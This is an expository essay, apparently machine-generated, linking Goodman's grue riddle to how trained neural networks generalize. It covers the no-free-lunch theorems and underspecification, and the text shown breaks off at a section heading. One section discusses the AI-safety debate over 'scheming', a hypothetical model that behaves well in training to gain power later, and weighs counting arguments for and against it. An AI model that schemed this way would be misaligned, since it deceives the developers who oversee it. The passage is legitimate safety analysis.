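# Goodman's new riddle of induction and how trained neural networks generalize

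## The grue riddle and what it means for a trained model

The new riddle of induction is the problem that one set of observations can support two contradictory predictions, depending on the terms used to describe the observations. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman published a first version in 1946 and developed it in lectures at the University of London in 1953, which appear in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman 1983). Trained neural networks, the software behind current image classifiers and chatbots, face the same problem. A network that fits every example in its training data could still handle new inputs in many different ways, and the data do not determine which.

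### Hume's problem and Goodman's

Goodman started from a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume asked why we should apply what we learn from some objects to other objects or later times. If yesterday's bread was nourishing and today's loaf has the same colour and consistency, people expect it to nourish them too. Hume accepted that people expect this, but he wanted to know what argument leads them from the first loaf to the second.

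Hume could find only two kinds of argument for expecting the future to resemble the past, and neither works. A demonstrative argument, like one in geometry, establishes things whose denial is a contradiction, but a loaf that looks the same as earlier ones and fails to nourish involves no contradiction. An argument from experience might be that the future has resembled the past so far. But every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so this one is circular. In *The Problem of Induction*, Leah Henderson calls the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones the Uniformity Principle. Hume thought people make the inference anyway out of custom. After seeing flame and heat together often enough, the mind expects heat when it meets flame.

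Critics complained that Hume's appeal to custom explains where predictions come from but not whether they are justified. Goodman thought this was unfair to Hume. He argued that even the rules of deductive logic are justified only by their fit with the inferences people accept, and that people revise both the rules and the inferences until they agree. A careful description of good inductive practice would therefore be a respectable answer to the question of whether predictions are justified.

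Hume's description was too loose, because only some regularities produce expectations. Goodman told his London audience that every word they had heard so far had come before the final sentence of the lecture, but he hoped they would not expect the same of every word still to come.

Even if we grant the Uniformity Principle, it gives no predictions, because any future will resemble the past in some respect. Hume's problem is why the future should resemble the past, and Goodman's is in which respects. Scorzato (2025) draws much the same distinction in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, saying that people may have to accept that they lack the justification Hume wanted, but that the new riddle is not about that lack.

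### Grue and bleen

Goodman made the point with two invented colour words. Fix some future time *t*, say the first moment of 2030. Then, for any thing *x*:

- *x* is **grue** if and only if either someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is green, or nobody examines *x* before *t* and *x* is blue.
- *x* is **bleen** if and only if either someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is blue, or nobody examines *x* before *t* and *x* is green.

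The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes an imaginary gemmologist whose notebook entries each record an emerald, a place, a date before *t* and the colour green. Every entry would remain true if the gemmologist replaced "green" with "grue", so the notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But an emerald first dug up after *t* will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. The same evidence supports both predictions, and they cannot both be right. Any other property could replace blue in the definition of grue.

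Many retellings have the emeralds turn from green to blue at *t*, which the philosopher David Corfield identifies as a mistake about Goodman's example in the 2008 chapter *Projection and Projectability*. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) define grue this way in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, as green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. On the original definition, no stone changes colour. An emerald that someone examined last year and found green is grue, and it will still be both green and grue after *t* because the date of its first examination is fixed. If all emeralds were grue, some would be green and others would have been blue all along, and people would happen to examine all the green ones before *t*.

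Both versions raise much the same riddle, and the slip doesn't harm the argument by Aaronson and colleagues. But the original version fits machine learning better, because a model in use is mostly applied to new items, and the worry is seldom that its old training examples have changed.

### The symmetry argument

Most people's first reaction is that grue is a cheat, because its definition includes a date and green's does not. In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap turned this reaction into a proposal. He called a predicate "positional" if it can be defined only by mentioning a particular time or place, and proposed that induction use purely qualitative predicates instead. Goodman's reply goes as follows.

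1. Take something that someone examines before *t*. By the definitions above, it is grue exactly when it is green, and bleen exactly when it is blue.
2. Take something that nobody examines before *t*. It is grue exactly when it is blue, and bleen exactly when it is green.
3. Read both lines from right to left. A thing is green exactly when either someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or nobody does and it is bleen. Blue comes out the same way with grue and bleen exchanged.
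4. A speaker who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would therefore need a date to explain "green" and "blue", and would find them just as contrived as English speakers find "grue".

The symmetry can be stated exactly for things that are green or blue. Let *g* be 1 for green and 0 for blue, let *u* be 1 for grue and 0 for bleen, and let *s* be 0 for things examined before *t* and 1 for everything else. Write ⊕ for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Then *u* = *g* ⊕ *s*. Combining with *s* again undoes the change, so *g* = *u* ⊕ *s*. The two definitions have the same length and shape, and which predicate is defined using the date depends on which one the speaker started with.

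This result is about definitions, and green and grue still differ in other ways. A person can tell that a stone is green by looking at it, but must also know the date to tell that it is grue. That difference comes from human eyesight, not from the logic of the two words, and it may matter less for software that receives the date as another number alongside the colour.

A ban on dates would also exclude some good science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, a positional concept that cosmologists can legitimately use. An artificial predicate can also appear in a generalisation that everyone would accept. Corfield defines an "emeraphire" as an emerald if observed before *t* and a sapphire otherwise. All emeraphires are grue, as far as anyone knows, because those observed before *t* are green emeralds and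 the rest are blue sapphires.

Goodman called a predicate *projectible* when its observed instances give good reason to extend it to unobserved cases. Green is projectible and grue is not. They can't both be projectible, because projecting both would yield conflicting predictions about every emerald first examined after *t*. Yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same logical form. The same is true of two of Goodman's more ordinary examples. Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but observing that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is.

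Goodman concluded that logical form cannot determine which predicates to project. This undermined the hope of Carnap and others for an inductive logic that, like deductive logic, depends only on the form of sentences. Goodman's own test, entrenchment, is based on how often people have projected a predicate in the past.

### What a trained model is

The *Projectibility* entry notes that grue is an instance of an ordinary problem. However many points a scientist has plotted on a graph, many different curves pass through all of them but differ between and beyond those points. A trained model is, roughly, a curve fitted by a machine in a very large number of dimensions.

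A model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the word "cat" or "dog". A neural network computes this function using many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers, or labels, for a set of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, depend on a single number, the random seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights.

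The examples make up the training set. Practitioners usually assume that some probability distribution, which they call the training distribution, generated this set (*Robustness quantification*, 2025). They keep some of the data out of training and measure how often the trained model gets it right. Practitioners use this in-distribution accuracy to detect a model that has only memorised its examples, and to get a fair estimate of performance on further inputs from the same source.

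It gives no such estimate for inputs from elsewhere. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs the model later receives. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) defines covariate shift, which is especially relevant here, as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and correct output the same. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes machine learning as full of models that do very well in training and then fail in the world, because conditions changed or because the model had relied on confounding information.

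A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over another when both fit the data. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, report the standard argument that a learner needs such a bias to infer anything beyond its training data, since a learner that treated every fitting function alike would have no grounds for any particular prediction. The bias need not single out one function. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. The danger, according to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), is that these models generalise differently outside the training distribution.

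### Grue in a cat-and-dog classifier

Aaronson and colleagues give an almost exact version of the riddle for a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. By accident, the top-left pixel is red in every training image, but a later image has a yellow one. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The developers want the network to compute *x*. But it could instead learn *x* ⊕ *y*, which is the formula for grue with the pixel in place of the date. This formula gives the same answer as *x* on every training image and is nearly as easy for a network to represent, but it labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats whenever the pixel is yellow.

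The functions *x* and *x* ⊕ *y* agree on all the training data and disagree on some other inputs. The symmetry argument also applies to them. Aaronson and colleagues point out that one could set up the space of functions so that *x* ⊕ *y* was natural to express and *x* was complicated, and a learner using that space would settle on *x* ⊕ *y*.

| Goodman's riddle | A trained model | The classifier |
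|---|---|---|
| Emeralds | Inputs | Photographs |
| Colours in the notebook | Labels | "Cat" or "dog" |
| Time *t* | Edge of the training distribution | Corner pixel no longer red |
| The predicates green and grue | Rival functions | *x* and *x* ⊕ *y* |
| The habit of projecting green | Inductive bias | Whatever steers training to *x* |

Held-out testing cannot separate the two functions in this case. The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so they also have red corners, and both functions get all of them right. Likewise, the gemmologist could not separate the two hypotheses by testing them on a hundred emeralds set aside from the notebook, since all of them have dates before *t*.

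Nobody seriously expects a real network to swap cats and dogs because of one pixel. The possibility interests Aaronson and colleagues because the classic theorems of learning theory, from the 1980s, give no reason why it should not happen. Those theorems assume that the test inputs come from the training distribution, which is not the case here.

The comparison is inexact in two ways. Goodman stipulated a sharp cutoff, *t*, whereas the edge of a real training distribution is blurred, spans thousands of dimensions, and is often unknown to the people who collected the data. Also, nobody was tempted to project grue, but a training run can arrive at a rival function that its developers never thought of.

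### Time and place as inputs

Corfield, writing for machine-learning researchers in a book about shifts between training and test data, shows that the riddle applies even without a visible oddity such as a yellow pixel. Projecting a regularity to new times or places is already a covariate shift if time and place count among the input variables. Suppose each input records a stone's features and the date it was first examined. All the evidence then has dates before *t* and all the disputed predictions have dates after it, so the two sets do not overlap on that variable. No law has to change at *t*, because under either hypothesis colour is one fixed function of the inputs, and only the region the inputs come from changes.

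Developers normally leave the date out, which hides the shift. In doing so they assume that the date makes no difference. Corfield concludes that all learning faces covariate shift if "input variable" is defined broadly enough. Whether an input counts as in-distribution therefore depends partly on which variables someone chose to record, much as whether "grue" depends on a date varies with which words are treated as basic.

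According to Corfield, background knowledge makes the bet reasonable. If the top-left pixel were dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images in a set of handwritten digits, most people would carry on without worrying, because they know how digits work and can see that the corner is irrelevant. They would be much less sure if they saw the same numbers under meaningless labels. Given what we know of mineralogy and optics, there is no conceivable way for an emerald's date of discovery to affect its colour. Time does matter for leaves, so seeing green ones in May, June and July gives nobody confidence that leaves will be green in November.

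This is surely right about people, but the same riddle arises for mineralogy, which is itself the product of earlier inductions whose predicates somebody had to choose. A network trained from random weights on labelled photographs starts with no knowledge of mineralogy. Whatever guides its generalizations instead has to come from the design of the network, the training procedure or the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues similarly, from learning theory, that an account of why learning works has to defend a particular inductive bias.

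Which of a trained network's extrapolations are projectible, and why? Researchers can find out which function a training run has reached by feeding the network inputs from outside its training distribution and recording the outputs. But Goodman was looking for a good reason to trust one function over its rivals before the new inputs arrive, and these experiments alone do not provide one. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have looked for that reason in simplicity, similarity, established use and causal structure.

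## Why data alone never select one function

A more varied set of photographs would rule out the yellow-pixel function *x* ⊕ *y*, but it would leave other rivals in place. Whenever a dataset leaves some inputs out, anyone can build a rival to any classifier that matches it on the dataset and differs from it on the missing inputs.

### Building a rival to order

Take a classifier *f* that answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *S* be the set of inputs in its training data. Define a second function *f*′ by two rules:

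- if *x* is in *S*, then *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*);
- if *x* is not in *S*, then *f*′(*x*) = 1 − *f*(*x*).

Let *s*(*x*) be 0 if *x* is in the training set *S* and 1 otherwise, and let *f*′ = *f* ⊕ *s*. Then *f*′ fits the training data exactly as well as *f* does and contradicts *f* on every other input. If *f* is correct on 90% of those other inputs, *f*′ is correct on 10% of them. This is the definition of grue, with "in the training data" in place of "examined before *t*".

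A held-out test rules out *f*′, since held-out inputs lie outside *S*. But we can add those inputs to *S* and define a new function that reverses *f* only outside the larger set. We can repeat this after every further test, until the tests have covered every possible input. These functions are contrived, but rejecting them for that reason relies on something other than the data.

### Counting the functions that fit

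Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine a learner that uses three yes/no features to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Say each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A function labels each kind tasty or not, so even this small case has 2⁸ = 256 rival functions.

Suppose the learner has data on five kinds of bowl. The four cold kinds were not tasty, and the hot, dull, odourless kind was. "Hot bowls are tasty" fits these data. So do seven other functions, because each of the three untried kinds, all hot, can have either label. The table lists all eight functions and the errors that three learners would make if each function were the true one. Learner A predicts yes for all three untried kinds, learner B predicts no for all three, and learner C predicts yes, no, yes.

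| Hot, dull, smelly | Hot, bright, odourless | Hot, bright, smelly | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Each untried kind is tasty under four functions and not tasty under the other four, so any prediction about it is right under four and wrong under four. Every learner therefore makes 12 errors in 24 predictions, an average error rate of one half, no matter how it arrives at its predictions.

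### What a uniform prior assumes

Counting every function equally amounts to a uniform prior. A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive, and a uniform one gives each hypothesis the same probability, here 1/256. As data come in, the learner discards the functions the data contradict and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

Before the first tasting, 128 of the 256 functions make a hot, bright, smelly bowl tasty, so the probability is one half. After five other kinds have been tasted, it is 4/8, and after seven it is 1/2. Each observation eliminates half of the surviving functions, but the rest remain evenly split on every unseen kind. In general, with *N* possible inputs and *n* of them seen, 2^(*N*−*n*) functions survive and exactly half of them output yes on any unseen input, so the probability stays at one half however many inputs have been seen.

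A uniform prior is less open-minded than it looks, because holding it amounts to being certain that a separate toss of a fair coin fixed each label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this point to George Boole, who noticed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, earlier draws give no information about the other balls. Carnap rejected the corresponding rule in 1950 because it meant never letting experience influence expectations.

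A different uniform prior does allow learning. It assigns equal probability to each possible *number* of tasty kinds, from zero to eight, and divides that probability equally among the arrangements with that number. If *k* of the first *n* kinds were tasty, the probability that the next one is tasty is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so it is 2/7 after one tasty kind in five. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz favours this sort of prior, which is uniform over frequencies. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that statistical physics has had great success with distributions that are uniform over patterns.

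Goodman would have had another objection. Suppose a kind is "grasty" if it is one of the five already tried and is tasty, or if it is untried and not tasty. One of the five tried kinds is grasty. A prior that spreads probability evenly over the number of grasty kinds gives the next kind a 2/7 probability of being grasty, and therefore a 5/7 probability of being tasty. Someone who uses a frequency prior has to choose whether to count tasty kinds or grasty ones. The prior over all 256 functions treats the two properties alike, but only because results from the tried kinds don't change its probabilities for the untried ones.

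### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, and they became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The version for learning from labelled examples, as Wolpert restates it, rests on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible inputs and outputs.
- A learning algorithm is any rule, possibly with some randomness, that takes a training set and returns a function.
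- The training labels depend only on the true function's values at the training inputs, so they leak nothing about its values elsewhere.
- The error measure ignores inputs that were in the training set.
- The scoring is "homogeneous": added up over all the possible correct answers, every guess costs the same. Right-or-wrong scoring meets this condition. Squared error does not, since a guess near the middle of the scale is safer than one at the end.

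The distribution of errors, summed over all possible true functions, is then the same for every learning algorithm. With two labels and right-or-wrong scoring, the average error is one half. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on data kept out of training, performs the same on average as "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

In realistic cases, this result hardly depends on excluding the training inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs with 40 yes/no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples. Excluding the training inputs then changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

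A more common complaint is that the real world is not uniformly random. Wolpert replies that the theorem doesn't claim it is. The uniform average is a tool for comparing algorithms, and saying that the true distribution is non-uniform, without saying how, gives no reason to prefer any algorithm. Wolpert also proves a version that averages over all possible priors, in which each algorithm again wins as often as it loses.

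Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded. Weighting all priors equally raises the same doubt one level up, and they think the burden is on Wolpert to justify the weighting. They keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This claim is harder to dispute and is enough for Goodman's purposes.

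### Hume's problem or Goodman's?

Machine-learning researchers, including Wolpert, usually describe the theorem as a mathematical form of Hume's argument. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, thinks Goodman is the better comparison. The proof pairs each concept that a learner gets right on new data with one that it gets wrong. As with "green" and "grue", the construction above produces the second concept by copying the first inside the training set and reversing it outside. Lauc reads the theorem as showing that we can learn anything at all from the data, which was Goodman's complaint, rather than that we can learn nothing from them.

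Lauc then restates the riddle in the theorem's form by keeping an inductive strategy, such as expecting more of the same, and varying the language in which it is applied. In English, this strategy predicts that the next emerald will be green, but in a language that treats "grue" as basic, it predicts blue. Averaged over all possible languages, the strategy does no better than guessing. Lauc concedes that the theorem covers every learner and every concept, while Goodman constructed a single example.

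This difference matters more than Lauc allows. The theorem holds only for the full set of functions or for a subset with a special symmetry, which Lauc notes very few subsets have. Suppose background knowledge rules out all but the first, second and last rows of the oatmeal table. Learner A now makes four errors in total and learner B makes five, so they no longer tie. The riddle remains, because the function behind B's predictions is still on the list and still fits the data. Goodman needed only one such rival, and he never claimed that all functions deserve equal weight.

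The traditional attribution to Hume also has some support. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the theorems with the first half of Hume's argument, that no contradiction follows from supposing that an inductive method fails. The theorems establish this for each learner by producing a possible situation in which it fails. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat Goodman's riddle as the separate problem of describing what counts as an inductive method, and point out that the theorems avoid it by covering every rule of extrapolation, sensible or not. So Lauc seems right about how the proof works, but its conclusion, that pure reasoning cannot favour one learner over another, is closer to Hume.

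### Justification relative to a choice of functions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to the theorems is that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate functions that the user chooses. The class contains the user's assumptions about the problem, and we can evaluate how well the algorithm does given those assumptions.

Their chief example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function in the class with the fewest errors on the training data. Let *F* be a finite class with |*F*| functions, and let the *n* training examples come independently from one distribution *D*. Write "error" for the probability of a wrong answer on a new example from *D*. The guarantee is that, on average over training sets,

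error of the chosen function ≤ lowest error in *F* + √(ln|*F*| / 2*n*).

For a million functions and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.026, so the method comes within about 2.6 percentage points of the best function in *F*. The reverse method, which picks the function with the *most* training errors, comes equally close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it perverse to call these two methods equally justified. This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because, under a uniform prior, the best and worst functions in *F* would nearly always both have errors close to one half, so choosing well would gain almost nothing.

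The formula also shows how the method avoids the copy-and-reverse rival. That rival depends on the training set, and a fixed class of modest size cannot contain one for every possible training set. If *F* does contain every function on *N* possible inputs, then ln|*F*| = *N* ln 2, and with fewer than *N* examples the last term is above 0.58, so the guaranteed limit on error is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing by coin toss.

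But this only moves Goodman's riddle to the choice of class. If a developer includes only one of *x* and *x* ⊕ *y* in the class for the cat-and-dog problem, the algorithm will return that one, with the same guarantee either way. If the class contains both, they fit the training data equally well, and the algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the class needs its own justification, that this will rest on earlier inductions, and that justifying those soon leads beyond machine learning to the general problem of induction.

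Moving the riddle may still be useful. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argue that every induction needs some assumption but that no single assumption underlies them all. A developer can investigate whether corner pixels have anything to do with species, whereas nobody knows how to investigate whether nature is uniform. The developer's investigation still faces Goodman's riddle, as mineralogy did, but it can draw on far more evidence than the original photographs.

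The reply is weakest for neural networks. The class is then every function that the network can compute with some setting of its weights, and large networks can represent practically any continuous function, so choosing that class assumes almost nothing. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, the effective assumption comes from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. It tends to reach settings that are simple in certain respects, out of the huge number that produce no training errors. Nobody chose that tendency in the way a statistician chooses a hypothesis class, and researchers are still working out what it is.

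### What the guarantee covers

Under guarantees of this kind, a function chosen for its low error on a large enough sample from *D*, the training distribution, will also have low error on further examples from *D*. These guarantees cannot distinguish between functions that differ only on inputs *D* never produces. The error rates of any two functions under *D* differ by at most the probability that *D* produces an input on which they disagree. If *D* never produces a yellow corner pixel, *x* and *x* ⊕ *y* have the same error rate, however many examples the developer collects. If *D* produces a yellow corner once in a million images, their error rates can differ by at most one in a million. If a new camera then produces yellow corners in 30% of images, *x* ⊕ *y* will mislabel that 30% if *x* makes no mistakes.

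The guarantee depends on independent sampling from one distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say one can relax this assumption somewhat but not by much. The assumption excludes any distribution shift, such as the one that distinguishes green from grue.

Overfitting differs from the yellow-pixel failure. An overfitted function makes errors even on new examples from the training distribution, so held-out tests detect it. A dispute in AI safety depends partly on this difference.

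### Counting arguments about scheming

In AI safety, "scheming" is the hypothetical case of a model that behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal, typically by helping it gain power later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger points out that such a model would behave the same in training as one that had the intended goal. Developers therefore cannot tell the two apart by observing behaviour in training, and which one training produces depends on inductive bias. To make a first estimate of how likely each type is, Hubinger counts the possible models of that type.

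Carlsmith (2023) sets out the argument more fully in *Scheming AIs* and thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of it. A non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to perform well in training. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, which says that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

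Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. In the parody, networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do anything on new inputs, so more functions overfit than generalise and training should nearly always produce overfitting. They count the functions for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit all 992 examples. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to compute, but the network still learned to add.

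Real networks can represent rivals like *f*′, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on the same test.

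Hubinger responded that one should count the ways of implementing a function, such as programs or settings of the weights, rather than the functions themselves, and that simple functions have many more implementations. If a program has 100 bits and a function uses only 10 of them, the other 90 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰ programs implement that function. A function that needs 30 bits has 2⁷⁰, about a million times fewer. Counted this way, functions that generalise can outnumber those that overfit. This defends counting arguments against the parody, but the defence depends mostly on an assumption about simplicity. Hubinger also conceded that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to do this count for scheming.

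Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give possibilities equal probability when nothing favours any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. Dividing possible AI systems by their goals is likewise only one way to divide them, just as one could count either tasty or grasty kinds of oatmeal.

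A reader of the post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction under almost any reasonable division. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs. The proportion of candidates with a property is a poor guide to the outcome when a strong selection process is at work and nobody has described what it favours.

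But Belrose and Pope's parody has its own weakness. An overfitted network fails on new problems from the training distribution, while a schemer, by definition, would solve them. Networks' success at addition shows that training avoids overfitting, but it is much weaker evidence that training avoids functions that differ from the intended one only in circumstances absent from training. Belrose and Pope do cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different. That evidence is more relevant, but it covers only the kinds of difference those researchers tested.

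Carlsmith's looser version survives better than the strict one, because its conclusion is only that we should be cautious when we lack information. If all we know is that someone ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, Carlsmith argues, it would be odd to feel sure that they did not eat Chinese food. But evidence about the diner's tastes should quickly outweigh the count. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. To support so low a figure, they need evidence that training actively disfavours schemers, because refuting a counting argument is not enough. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith has replied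 that evidence of this sort would be worth much more than further argument about counting.

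## Equally accurate models that behave differently

Ordinary training avoids functions like *f*′, which reverse their answers on every new input, but different training runs can still learn different functions. Researchers have trained one network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and got models that score almost identically on held-out examples but disagree widely on other inputs.

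D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this underspecification in systems for vision, medicine and language in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure's near-optimal set contains all the models it could return whose expected error on the training distribution is about equally low. A procedure that selects models only by this error chooses arbitrarily from the set, even if one of the models does exactly what the developers want.

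### Structural and underspecified failures

Some failures under distribution shift have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that the best model on the training distribution has to use the misleading feature.

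A failure is underspecified when a model that ignores the misleading feature does just as well in-distribution, but nothing in the training procedure selects that model. The yellow-pixel classifier would fail this way.

Retraining with different seeds helps distinguish structural failures from underspecification. A structural failure should appear in every run, because all the runs approach the same misleading optimum, while a failure caused by underspecification should appear in only some. Fixing a structural failure by forcing the model to ignore the ink lowers in-distribution accuracy, but fixing underspecification by ruling out the bad models in a near-optimal set need not.

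### An epidemic with two forecasts

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues has only two adjustable numbers. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of *N* people into the susceptible (*S*), the infected (*I*) and the recovered (*R*). Infected people transmit the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average, so the number of infected people changes at the rate

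d*I*/d*t* = β(*S*/*N*)*I* − *I*/*D*.

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to (β − 1/*D*)*I*. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or *D* separately.

Suppose one forecaster chooses β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, which describes a disease that spreads slowly and lasts a long time, and another chooses β = 1.2 and *D* = 1, which describes one that spreads fast and ends quickly. Both growth rates are 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1 and 1.2 − 1). In a city of a million people with 10 infected, both forecasters expect about 74 infected people ten days later, so the early data cannot rule out either forecast.

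The forecasts separate as susceptible people run out. Let *R*₀ = β*D*, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. This is 3 for the slow disease and 1.2 for the fast one. Infections peak when *S*/*N* has fallen to 1/*R*₀, and the standard formula for the share of the population infected at that moment is

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln *R*₀)/*R*₀.

For *R*₀ = 3 this gives 30%, or 300,000 people in the city ill at once. For *R*₀ = 1.2 it gives about 1.5%, or 15,000.

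D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so the model they fitted had the correct form and they only had to find its two numbers. They used gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step, and the forecast depended on the initial guess for *D*. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

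This is close to Goodman's riddle, with the early case counts corresponding to the observations in the gemmologist's notebook. But neither forecast includes a cutoff date, and neither disease is a more contrived hypothesis than the other, so the objection that grue is artificial does not apply here.

### Retraining image classifiers

Nobody can list the near-optimal set of a large network in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained the same network repeatedly with different seeds, confirmed that the models were equally accurate in-distribution, and then gave them stress tests. These tests evaluate models on inputs chosen to reveal differences that don't show up in in-distribution accuracy.

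They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier already trained on about 300 million images, in 30 separate runs. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The stress tests included corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

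| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would handle the corrupted images. BiT was much more accurate on every test, but its runs still differed, so the extra training data had not removed the underspecification.

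Averages understate how much models disagree, because two models with the same score can make different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

Some of the variation in accuracy between training runs is due to chance in which examples the test set contains. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that the test error of the smaller version of BERT, a language model, had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across 1,000 fine-tuning runs on one task. The paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with unlimited test examples. For the larger version, the estimated fall was only from 2.24 points to 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. D'Amour and colleagues checked for the same problem by comparing the variation in accuracy with what they would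 expect if errors fell on the runs at random. The variation was no larger than chance would produce on ordinary ImageNet images, but it was larger on ObjectNet (*p* = 0.002 for ResNet-50).

### Medical models

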